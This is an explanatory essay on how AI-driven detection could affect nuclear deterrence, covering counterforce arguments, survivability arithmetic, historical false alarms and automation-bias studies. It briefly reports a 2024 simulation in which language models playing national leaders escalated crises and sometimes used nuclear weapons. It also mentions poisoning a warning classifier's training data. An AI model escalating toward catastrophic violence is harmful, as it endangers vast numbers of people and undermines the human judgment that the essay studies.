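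*AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* (Chen) reports the boldest recent claim, from a study in China's defence industry. Such a figure depends on how much the navy knows about the submarine's location when the hunt begins, because a submarine it has already located is in far more danger than one somewhere in 5 million square km.

China is also building sensors. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes a planned network in five layers from the seabed to space. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China's seabed capabilities could complicate Western naval operations over time. Close to China, the network would first threaten the American attack submarines that might trail Chinese missile submarines. It could therefore make China's missile submarines safer even if it never located an American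 missile submarine.

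## Would better detection weaken nuclear deterrence?

No public evidence shows that any state could find all the launchers and submarines of a large nuclear adversary. Better detection could still weaken deterrence if a government believed it could disarm an adversary, or feared that an adversary could disarm it. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) is the best-known argument that technology is making nuclear forces more vulnerable to disarming strikes.

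### The case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable

Deterrence depends on a country having enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to retaliate. Lieber and Press argue that accurate warheads have made hardened silos and shelters less protective, that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and that arms cuts since the Cold War have left fewer targets to destroy.

According to a 2018 article in the newsletter *Physics and Society*, a warhead on the best US ICBM in 1985 had a 54% chance of destroying a Soviet silo, so two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 42 intact. By the article's calculation, a similar strike in 2018 could have destroyed all 200. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives two modern ICBM warheads a 96% chance of destroying one silo. That would leave eight of the 200 intact, so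 the 2018 result presumably relies on other improvements the article describes, such as aiming a reserve missile at the target of any missile that fails.

Attackers used to gain little by firing more than two warheads at a silo. A nuclear explosion can destroy other warheads that arrive within three to five seconds of it. After six to eight seconds, an explosion on the ground also produces a dust cloud that destroys warheads arriving later. If the first warhead missed, this dust would protect the silo from the others. That rarely happens now, because modern warheads rarely miss.

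Machine learning matters most for its effect on concealment. Press expects it to get better at picking launchers and submarines out of background noise as armed forces train it on more data. Lieber and Press used commercial mapping software to model how well US radar satellites and drones could already observe North Korea's roads. In their model, satellites could image the roads around missile bases at least once every 90 minutes. Existing drones, including stealthy ones that could probably fly inside North Korea, could watch the whole road network continuously.

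The model leaves out optical satellites, allied satellites and ground sensors, so it may understate US coverage. But it measures whether a sensor could observe a road, not whether anyone would recognise a launcher on it. At 40 km/h a launcher can travel 60 km in 90 minutes, so continuous tracking would depend on the drones, some of which would have to survive over a hostile country. Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that the result does not apply directly to much bigger countries like Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and Russia about 140 times.

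An attacker that can intercept a few missiles does not have to destroy every launcher. Press writes that new semiconductors have made US naval radars 35 times more sensitive, which would let a small number of ships protect an area the size of the United States. He thinks such a defence could "mop up" a few surviving missiles, but does not expect it to be impenetrable. A more sensitive radar still has to distinguish warheads from decoys.

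If these claims are right, a government might be tempted to strike first in a crisis or a war. Lieber and Press think this ability could benefit the United States. For example, if North Korea began to use nuclear weapons in a war, American forces could try to destroy its remaining weapons. But they accept that this ability could set off arms races.

### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose an attacker targets 100 launchers and has an independent probability *p* of destroying each one. On average 100(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*^100. If *p* is 95%, five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is about 0.6%. If *p* is 99%, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

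These probabilities cover the whole kill chain. If the attacker finds a launcher 98% of the time, tracks it until impact 98% of the time and then destroys it 98% of the time, the overall probability of success is only 94%. A classifier that found the launcher every time would raise the overall probability to 96%.

A smaller arsenal is much more likely to be destroyed completely. With 20 launchers instead of 100, and *p* still at 95%, the chance that none survives is 36%. This is why Lieber and Press warn that further arms cuts could make a disarming strike more tempting.

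The launchers' fates are unlikely to be independent, because crews use similar vehicles, camouflage and radios, and one mistake in the attacker's software could save many launchers at once. Suppose the attacker's system normally has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, but there is a 10% chance that the defender has changed something important, such as its nets or radio procedures, which lowers that figure to 59%. On average, five launchers still survive. However, the chance that none survives is 33%, compared with 0.6% if the launchers' fates were independent, and if the defender has made such a change, about 41 survive. Shared errors therefore make both complete success and disastrous failure more likely for the attacker than the average suggests.

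A missile defence improves the attacker's chances further. If each missile carries one warhead and the defence has an independent 80% chance of stopping each missile that survives the strike, a launcher with a 5% chance of surviving has a 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, chance of getting a warhead through. The chance that no warhead lands is then 37%, the same as if the strike had a 99% chance of destroying each launcher and the attacker had no missile defence.

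| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead lands, with an 80% defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An 80% defence is a generous assumption. If each missile carried three warheads, the 37% in the second row would fall to about 8%. Decoys could weaken the defence even more. Five surviving missiles, each with one warhead and ten convincing decoys, would release 55 objects. At four interceptors per object, the 44 present US interceptors would cover 11 of them, and about four of the five warheads would get through. Even so, the defence would face far fewer objects than the 1,100 that all 100 launchers would release.

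### Can the hiders keep up?

In letters to *Physics and Society*, the physicist Rachel Carr and the nuclear engineer Thomas MacDonald object that Lieber and Press's article lists improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding. Carr and MacDonald expect states to jam sensor networks and attack satellites. Lieber and Press reply that countermeasures can work but that rich countries will afford them more easily. They add that missile crews have a harder job than they did a few decades ago because they must now time their movements around radar satellites and look out for hidden ground sensors.

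Sensors have become much cheaper. According to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024), a French imaging satellite of the late 1980s cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres, while a current commercial one costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. But hiding can be cheap too, and Fetter and Sankaran think the new technologies may also help states deceive their adversaries. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the hunters and the missiles as two systems that evolve together, so we can't tell which side is ahead from the trend in sensors alone.

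Machine learning can also help states hide their nuclear missiles. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that states could build "fog-of-war machines". In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) explains that these would combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception. For instance, a state could broadcast a missile unit's radio traffic from an empty forest while the real unit stayed silent. Press replies that even AI sceptics concede that operators of nuclear forces will feel less sure their forces can survive.

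Submarines are the biggest gap in the vulnerability argument. In the 2019 correspondence *New Era or New Error?*, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking the US submarine force vulnerable. Saperstein had made a similar point in *Physics and Society*. Lieber and Press replied to him by pointing to the American trailing of Soviet submarines in the Cold War, and wrote that new American submarines would have to evade sensors developed over the next 30 to 40 years. Their reply shows that submarines are not always safe, but not that anyone can find American ones. The vulnerability argument therefore applies much more strongly to a small force of land-based launchers than to the United States.

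Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could endanger mutual deterrence between great powers. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who examined the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, said in a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a state able to undermine deterrence could have unrivalled power to coerce others, but they left open whether AI would give any state that ability. Even with much better software, the leading state would have to build and launch radars or lay hydrophones, which would take years and give its adversaries time to respond.

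### Would a few surviving missiles be enough?

Experts disagree about how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. Press describes optimists who think even a small chance of losing a couple of cities would stop almost any leader. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work even on an enraged or desperate leader in the middle of a war. The calculation for 100 launchers gives the optimists some support, because a strike with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher would still have a 63% chance of leaving at least one intact.

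The historical record also gives the optimists some support. Ludvik writes that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear states, whose arsenals have always been of doubtful ability to survive them, but have not carried one out in any such crisis. He attributes this to several factors, especially the weaker state's conventional forces. But there have been few such crises, and governments have not been willing to stake their security on the optimists being right. According to Press, nearly all nuclear states have sought forces that could be sure of retaliating.

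A cautious leader would also want proof that the attack would work. It takes about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system's success rate is at least 99%, and about 5,800 to be equally confident that it is at least 99.95%. A state can practise tracking an adversary's launchers in peacetime, but it cannot count the ones it missed, because only the adversary knows where all of them were. It also cannot practise against the routes and hiding places that crews save for a war.

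Secrecy makes it hard for the defender to be confident too. Press thinks that even Russia and China are probably unsure how well their forces would survive. They can't rule out that American tracking works, even though the United States can't prove that it does.

### How fear alone can do damage

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study that drew on expert workshops, concluded that AI could threaten strategic stability by 2040 even with modest technical progress. OODA Loop's summary, published under the same title, gave how adversaries may perceive AI as one reason. RAND's announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), said the main danger was that AI could encourage people to take enormous risks, and described AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely.

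The most obvious response to fear of a first strike is to build more launchers. Suppose a government wants a 95% chance that at least one launcher survives. If it thinks the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it needs 59 launchers. If it comes to believe the chance is 99%, it needs 299. A missile defence that intercepts 80% of warheads would have the same effect, because it would also reduce each launcher's chance of getting a warhead through from 5% to 1%. The government would build the extra launchers whether or not its belief was correct, and its adversary would then have a reason to build more warheads.

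Other responses are quicker and more dangerous. In a crisis a government can send its launchers out of their bases, which protects them but looks like preparation for an attack. It can adopt launch on warning. It can also let officers in the field fire if they lose contact with the capital. This makes it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but it means more people can start a nuclear war.

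In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) tentatively concludes that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in their nuclear forces in ways that could speed up escalation. If so, a state that fears its launchers will be found might automate its warning or response too hastily, even if its adversary's detection system works badly.

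A government can alarm its adversaries without intending to. Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States and China are launching satellites mainly for conventional military operations, but that these satellites could still make each country worry about its nuclear forces. Kemp's *Countering Mobile Missiles* proposes attacking the shorter-range missiles of countries such as China and Russia both before and after launch. Some Chinese missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so a campaign against conventional launchers might look to China like the start of a disarming strike.

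### China's silos

China's nuclear build-up fits this pattern. China has hundreds of new silos and, according to the Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces, is working towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". Press writes that China was for years the exception among nuclear states in accepting a vulnerable arsenal, but that it is now building one with which it could be sure of retaliating.

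A state that expected satellites and software to find its mobile launchers might well put missiles in silos, which it does not have to hide, and adopt a policy of launch on warning. At two warheads per silo, an attacker would need 600 warheads to strike 300 silos. There is also evidence, such as Li's 2007 study of US radar satellites, that Chinese experts feared tracking.

But that fear is older than modern machine learning. Li worried about the number and power of the satellites. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon planned to extend its AI search for launchers to China, so Chinese planners could have known of the plan before the silo fields became public in 2021. AI could therefore have influenced the decision, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

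There are other explanations that don't require AI. More missiles would help China overcome US missile defences and survive accurate conventional weapons. Press connects the change with China's growing power and more active foreign policy. No public Chinese document appears to give AI as the reason for the silos. Stronger evidence would be a change aimed specifically at sensors, such as a large purchase of decoys soon after China learned that US tracking had improved.

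### North Korea's incentives

North Korea is more exposed than China because it is small, has few long-range launchers, and faces adversaries that openly plan to strike them. South Korea's strategy includes destroying North Korean missiles before launch if an attack appears imminent. In 2022 North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law doesn't specify who would give the order, or whether officers in the field already have authority to fire.

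North Korea also hides its activities from satellites. Daily NK describes how crews prepare satellite launches at night and inside a movable building, so the rocket is visible only briefly. In 2015 and 2016 North Korea launched several missiles designed for submarines, but commercial satellite images showed very little of the preparations. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* describes a program that calculated when commercial satellites could observe the port of Sinpo. Its developer wanted to know whether North Korea was timing its work to fit the gaps between satellite passes or whether the images had missed it by chance.

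These reactions are good evidence that North Korea fears being watched and attacked, but ordinary satellites, accurate missiles and plans to kill its leaders are enough to explain them. In *Indo-Pacific Missile Arsenals*, Panda (2023) attributes the region's rising risk of nuclear escalation to growing missile inventories on several sides. North Korea also has a reason to threaten early nuclear use that is unrelated to detection. Lieber told Inside Science that it makes sense for a weaker state to threaten nuclear escalation to force a stalemate. AI could strengthen these incentives, but the public evidence doesn't show that it already has.

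### Striking first because of a forecast

Some of the Pentagon research that Reuters revealed aimed to predict a missile launch from the preparations for it. Attacking launchers before they fire is a normal military aim in a conventional war, and the Atlantic Council has published an argument for doing more of it. Such a forecast is much more dangerous when nobody has fired yet and the missiles are nuclear.

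Suppose an adversary has 100 missiles, and a first strike would leave five on average. If *q* is the probability that the adversary is about to attack, a state can expect 100*q* missile hits on average if it waits and five if it strikes first. A leader who counted only those hits would strike first whenever *q* exceeded 5%. If better detection allowed the strike to destroy 99 missiles instead of 95, the threshold would fall to 1%, so the leader would need less evidence of an impending attack before striking.

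Now suppose a real attack is coming in one crisis out of every 1,000. A forecasting model recognises 95% of real preparations for an attack and wrongly predicts an attack in 1% of the other crises. When it predicts an attack, the probability that one is coming is

0.001 × 0.95 ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.7%.

The chance of an attack exceeds the 5% threshold, so a leader following the rule would launch a nuclear first strike even though there is a 91% chance that no attack is coming. The rule is bad because it leaves out the people the strike would kill and the alternatives to striking. But a frightened government with little time might reason this way.

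A real forecast would probably be less reliable than the example assumes. No nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so engineers would have to train the model on exercises, missile tests and simulations. A crew that leaves its base because it fears a first strike may behave much like a crew that is preparing one. If the model predicts an attack and the government using it puts its forces on alert, the other government may send out more launchers, which would make the forecast look even more convincing.

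von Hippel (2017), in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, opens his response to Lieber and Press with a warning from William Perry, a former US defence secretary: "The threat was always that we would blunder into a nuclear war." The best protection against acting on a bad forecast is a force that can survive an attack. Press argues that a state with several kinds of nuclear forces doesn't have to interpret ambiguous signs of an attack in the most pessimistic way. It can send bombers to other airfields, call the other government and wait.

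### When surveillance reassures

The same forecasting model can also calm a crisis. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that an adversary is about to attack, and the model finds no sign of preparations. Because the model would miss only 5% of real preparations, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.6%. Space War's *By 2040 artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, which carries RAND's announcement, says that AI could strengthen stability "under fortuitous circumstances" by making intelligence collection and analysis more accurate.

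The leader gets less reassurance if the adversary can hide its preparations. If the model would miss half of them, the same finding would reduce the probability only from 10% to about 5%. Methods that protect a launcher from a first strike, such as tunnels and night movements, also make it harder for the adversary to show that it isn't preparing an attack.

Reassurance requires much less detail than a disarming strike. According to Fetter and Sankaran, one company's 21 imaging satellites could photograph a place six times a day on average. That may be often enough to show that most launchers are still at their bases, and an analyst might be able to count them. But a launcher that left just after one picture could be 160 km away by the next, so the pictures would be of little use for targeting moving launchers. Continuous tracking would reassure the watching state somewhat more, but it would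 give the watched state much more reason to fear a disarming strike.

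## Could a mistaken machine detection lead to nuclear war?

Every warning of a nuclear missile attack has so far been false, and someone has always recognised the mistake before anyone fired. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 show how people caught these mistakes. The warning systems of the time did not depend on machine learning, so whether it would have helped in each case is a matter of judgement.

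The United States handled missile alarms in three stages, according to a Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, 1980). Duty officers at four command posts first conferred about any odd detection. If the commander of NORAD saw a possible threat, a second conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have included the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held thousands of routine first-stage conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second stage, and none reached the third.

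### The simulated attack of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American nuclear bombers and ICBMs.

The data came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which staff were using to test NORAD's new computers. Its output somehow passed to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. UPI (2019) repeats the popular story that an officer loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion.

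In a memo to President Jimmy Carter attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), defence secretary Harold Brown explained what had stopped the alarm. The other command posts received some data straight from the sensors as well as NORAD's processed version. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the two did not match. The warning satellites were working and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles. The officers ruled the attack false in less than six minutes.

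By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, however, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown's memo was written closer to the events, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

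Machine learning would probably have made this alarm worse. Engineers had designed the simulated attack to look real, and a classifier of mass attacks would have to learn from similar simulations. The classifier might well have rated the display a clear example of an attack. Software that compared the display with the raw sensor data would have caught the error, but a simple rule can do that without machine learning. NORAD responded by moving its testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

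### The faulty chip of 1980

NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the other command posts a message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

At 2:26 a.m. the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch but could not see what its own equipment was sending out. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed ICBMs. Later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles launched from submarines.

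According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and displays at the command posts showed different attacks. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the takeoff was part of the procedure already under way. The same fault caused another alarm three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

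In the best-known story from these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his military assistant reporting 250 Soviet missiles. The assistant then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 would also fit the chip failure.

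A better classifier would have made no difference in 1980, because the faulty chip corrupted messages after computers had analysed the sensor data. Software trained to notice implausible messages might have flagged the erratic missile counts, but the officers noticed these themselves. NORAD later changed the format of the test message and added software to check outgoing messages and a screen to display them.

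The two senators wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, but GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are right that starting a bomber's engines is many steps from an attack. But both alarms came when nobody particularly expected an attack. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the Archive summarises, points out that officers might have reacted more strongly during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night.

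### Sunlight on clouds in 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American ICBM launch, and then four more. The satellites viewed American missile fields from a shallow angle so a rising missile's plume would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflected off high clouds into a sensor, and the computers classified the reflections as plumes.

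Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, reported that the alarm was false. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. He had to decide before ground radar could help, because real missiles would still have been below its horizon. The radar later detected nothing. Much of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years afterwards.

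Of the four, this is the strongest case for machine learning. A classifier that had learned from similar glare might have discarded the detections before Petrov saw them. But the system was new and the alignment of Sun, cloud and satellite was unusual, so the training data might have contained nothing similar. A classifier could then have labelled the reflections as missiles with high confidence, and Petrov would have found it harder to disagree.

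His argument about the number of missiles also did not depend on image recognition. Engineers could add such a rule to the software, but it would not always be right, because an attacker might fire a small first salvo to blind the defender.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. It was larger and flew higher than earlier Norwegian research rockets, and on Russian radar its path at first resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers had to consider whether it carried a warhead that would explode high above Russia and disable the country's radars before a larger attack.

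The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, the device for communicating with his commanders. After several minutes of tracking, the officers could tell that the rocket would not land in Russia. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Some analysts doubt that Russian leaders ever thought an attack was likely.

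The radar had correctly detected a rocket, but its crew had not received the letter announcing the launch. Software that matched detections with launch notices would have helped, with or without machine learning. A classifier trained on earlier launches from Norway might have made things worse, because the new rocket would have looked less like those and more like a submarine's missile.

### What one alarm is worth

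Petrov and the American officers all considered how unlikely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule shows how much weight this probability, called the *prior*, deserves by combining it with the reliability of the detector.

Imagine a detector that catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Suppose the prior chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million, which amounts to one attack in 114 years. Over 114 years there would be about ten false alarms and one real one, so an alarm would mean roughly a one in eleven chance of attack. The exact calculation is the one for a classifier's precision, applied to hours:

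0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.00001 × 0.999999) ≈ 9%.

In a severe crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be one in a thousand per hour. The same alarm would then indicate a 99% chance of attack.

A second sensor works like the extra checks on a suspected mobile launcher. In this example, each independent alarm multiplies the odds of attack (the chance of attack divided by the chance of no attack) by 0.99 ÷ 0.00001, or 99,000. If a working sensor of the same quality gives no alarm, the odds fall by a factor of about 100, because it would miss only 1% of real attacks.

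| Evidence | Chance of attack if the prior is one in a million | Chance of attack if the prior is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 9% | 99% |
| A second, independent sensor also gives an alarm | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| A second sensor gives an alarm but always repeats the first one's errors | 9% | 99% |
| A second, independent sensor is working and reports nothing | 0.1% | 50% |

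The bottom row describes the alarms of 1979 and 1980. In quiet times, officers could dismiss an alarm because satellites and radars detected no missiles. In a severe crisis, the same evidence would have left them with even odds that the attack was real, which supports Sagan's argument.

Real warning systems are also less reliable than the invented detector. The four alarms that reached the second stage in 18 months average one every 3,300 hours or so, about 30 times the invented detector's rate. Nobody can measure the prior probability of an attack, so a leader has to guess it, and a leader who already expects an attack will find almost any alarm convincing.

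### Two sensors, one mistake

The US practice of checking infrared satellites against radar, which Hart and Goldwater call "dual phenomenology", also allows the satellites to be used to check the radar. The Moon caused a false report at a radar in Greenland in 1960, but it does not look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite.

Even a small overlap in the two sensors' errors makes a double alarm much less reliable. Suppose the second sensor gives a false alarm in one of every 100 cases where the first one does. In quiet times, alarms from both would then mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 99.99%, so about one in eleven double alarms would be false.

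Machine learning can create such an overlap between physically different sensors. If engineers train the satellite's classifier and the radar's classifier on the same simulated attacks, both may learn the same wrong assumption about what an attack looks like. The same program may even process data from two satellites, as SciTec says its software does for the Space Force. In that case, a second satellite's apparent confirmation of a launch may only repeat the classifier's mistake, although a different viewing angle would still protect against glare.

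Combining the data before officers see it is also risky. A program that merges satellite and radar data into one score, say a 97% chance of attack, may hide that the radar has detected nothing. In 1979 and 1980 officers caught the errors because they could see sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers. An upgrade that replaced those separate displays with a single combined one would remove that safeguard.

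### Unfamiliar events and false data

Several of the recorded alarms came from kinds of objects the warning system had not previously detected, or from ordinary objects in unusual positions. In October 1979, a radar on the US west coast detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and one at first appeared to be heading towards the United States. A classifier that could label such objects "unknown" would be safer, provided that officers had time to identify them.

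False data can enter by accident, as it did in 1979. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's March 1980 memo *False Events* describes another case, in which equipment matched a simulated target to a real one during tests of a new radar not yet in service. An adversary could also try to insert false data on purpose, which is called spoofing. It might replay altered radar signals, as the jammers that imitate warheads do, or break into the network that carries the data. If the system uses a learned classifier, the adversary could also slip mislabelled examples into the training data so that the software later ignores a certain kind of launch or reports one that isn't there.

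A third party might fake an attack to make two nuclear rivals fight, and a real attacker might first exhaust the warning crews with false alarms. Otherwise, a state has little reason to fake an attack on its enemy. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had dismissed the June alarm, and they asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. There appears to be no public case of anyone spoofing a nuclear warning system. Doing so through the sensors alone would be hard, because the attacker would have to feed matching false tracks to infrared satellites and radars at once. Corrupting the software that combines the data would be easier if the officers had no other source.

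### Attacks on the sensors, and less time

Armed forces use the same satellites and radars to warn of conventional and nuclear attacks. The American satellites that detected Iran's missiles in 2020, for example, are also used to detect nuclear launches. An enemy in a conventional war may therefore want to destroy such satellites and radars. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia.

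Losing a radar removes the evidence that could contradict a false satellite alarm, so the figure in the crisis column of the table stays at 99% instead of falling to 50%. The loss also makes an attack seem more likely, since a nuclear attacker might well begin by blinding the radars. A fused classifier adds a third problem if its designers never tested it with one source missing.

Having less time to decide makes all of these errors harder to correct. Brzezinski believed a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The officers in 1979 needed almost six minutes to rule out the attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when war plans gave the president the option of launching while an attack was under way. Before that, the United States had placed more emphasis on first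 confirming that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

One side's alert can also alarm the other. After the June 1980 incidents, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and do the same. An official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Forecasting software could strengthen this reaction if both sides used it, because each side's software might report the other's precautions as preparations for an attack.

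AI in non-nuclear military systems could also raise the risk of nuclear war. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that conventional uses of AI can shorten the time for decisions in a crisis. They add that advice from software whose reasoning is hidden can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

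### Do people trust the machine too much?

That bias is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The largest experiment on it in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

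People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Those with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to follow it, changing their answer 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right changed their answer 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every one wrong.

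Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right and the average person got only 53% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing. In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) therefore counted how often people accepted wrong advice. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

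In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%.

The cadets' training may explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets volunteered for the test, took it three years later than the public, and had done much better in practice (77% right against 52%). But the difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

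Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would suggest that distrust is the bigger problem. That figure is doubtful because some of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have already agreed with it. The study counted 1,592 rounds for the public, almost exactly the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the person's first answer.

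The cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they believed the adviser was well tested, and only 4.6% when they believed it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "well-tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets were responding to an undeserved reputation. A warning system that had been right for ten years would count as constantly accurate automation, and older research that the paper cites found that people make more of these errors with such automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

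People can also err by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew, under great stress, rejected its output.

These experiments did not measure how an officer would respond to a warning of nuclear attack. The volunteers sorted pictures of aircraft with nothing at stake, whereas a warning officer has colleagues, other sensors and a strong reason to doubt the warning. The experiments also could not test whether an officer would overlook an attack because the software had not reported one.

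In 2024, Rivera and colleagues simulated crises in which language models played national leaders. The models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The simulations tested the advice a model gives once a crisis has begun and did not measure how well software detects missiles.

### When AI would make warning safer

One argument for using AI in missile warning is that false alarms are common. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he was disturbed by how complacently officials handled them. A filter like the one for SBIRS false tracks could spare crews much of the routine work and leave them more attention for serious alerts. Software may also recognise a launch sooner or find the innocent explanation faster. If it had cut the checking time in 1979 from six minutes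 to two, a president with seven minutes to decide would have had five left instead of one.

But an alarm from a better detector is also more convincing. If engineers reduced the invented detector's false alarms tenfold, to one in a million hours, a single alarm in quiet times would mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. The danger depends on two numbers:

mistaken responses per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on a false alarm.

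Software that removed 80% of false alarms would lower the danger unless leaders became more than five times as likely to act on each one that remained. That could happen if the software removed the obvious mistakes and left only those that looked exactly like an attack, and if officers had stopped questioning it. Neither number is available in public data, so nobody can yet show that AI has made nuclear warning safer or more dangerous overall.

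SIPRI's researchers have tended to stress the dangers. In an undated announcement, SIPRI warned that nuclear-armed states could cause an accidental escalation by adopting AI too early. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (October 2025) acknowledges that AI improves speed and precision but predicts that the uncertainty it brings will raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear use. Both concern AI in nuclear and military systems generally, and much of the danger they describe comes from how states would use the technology under pressure.

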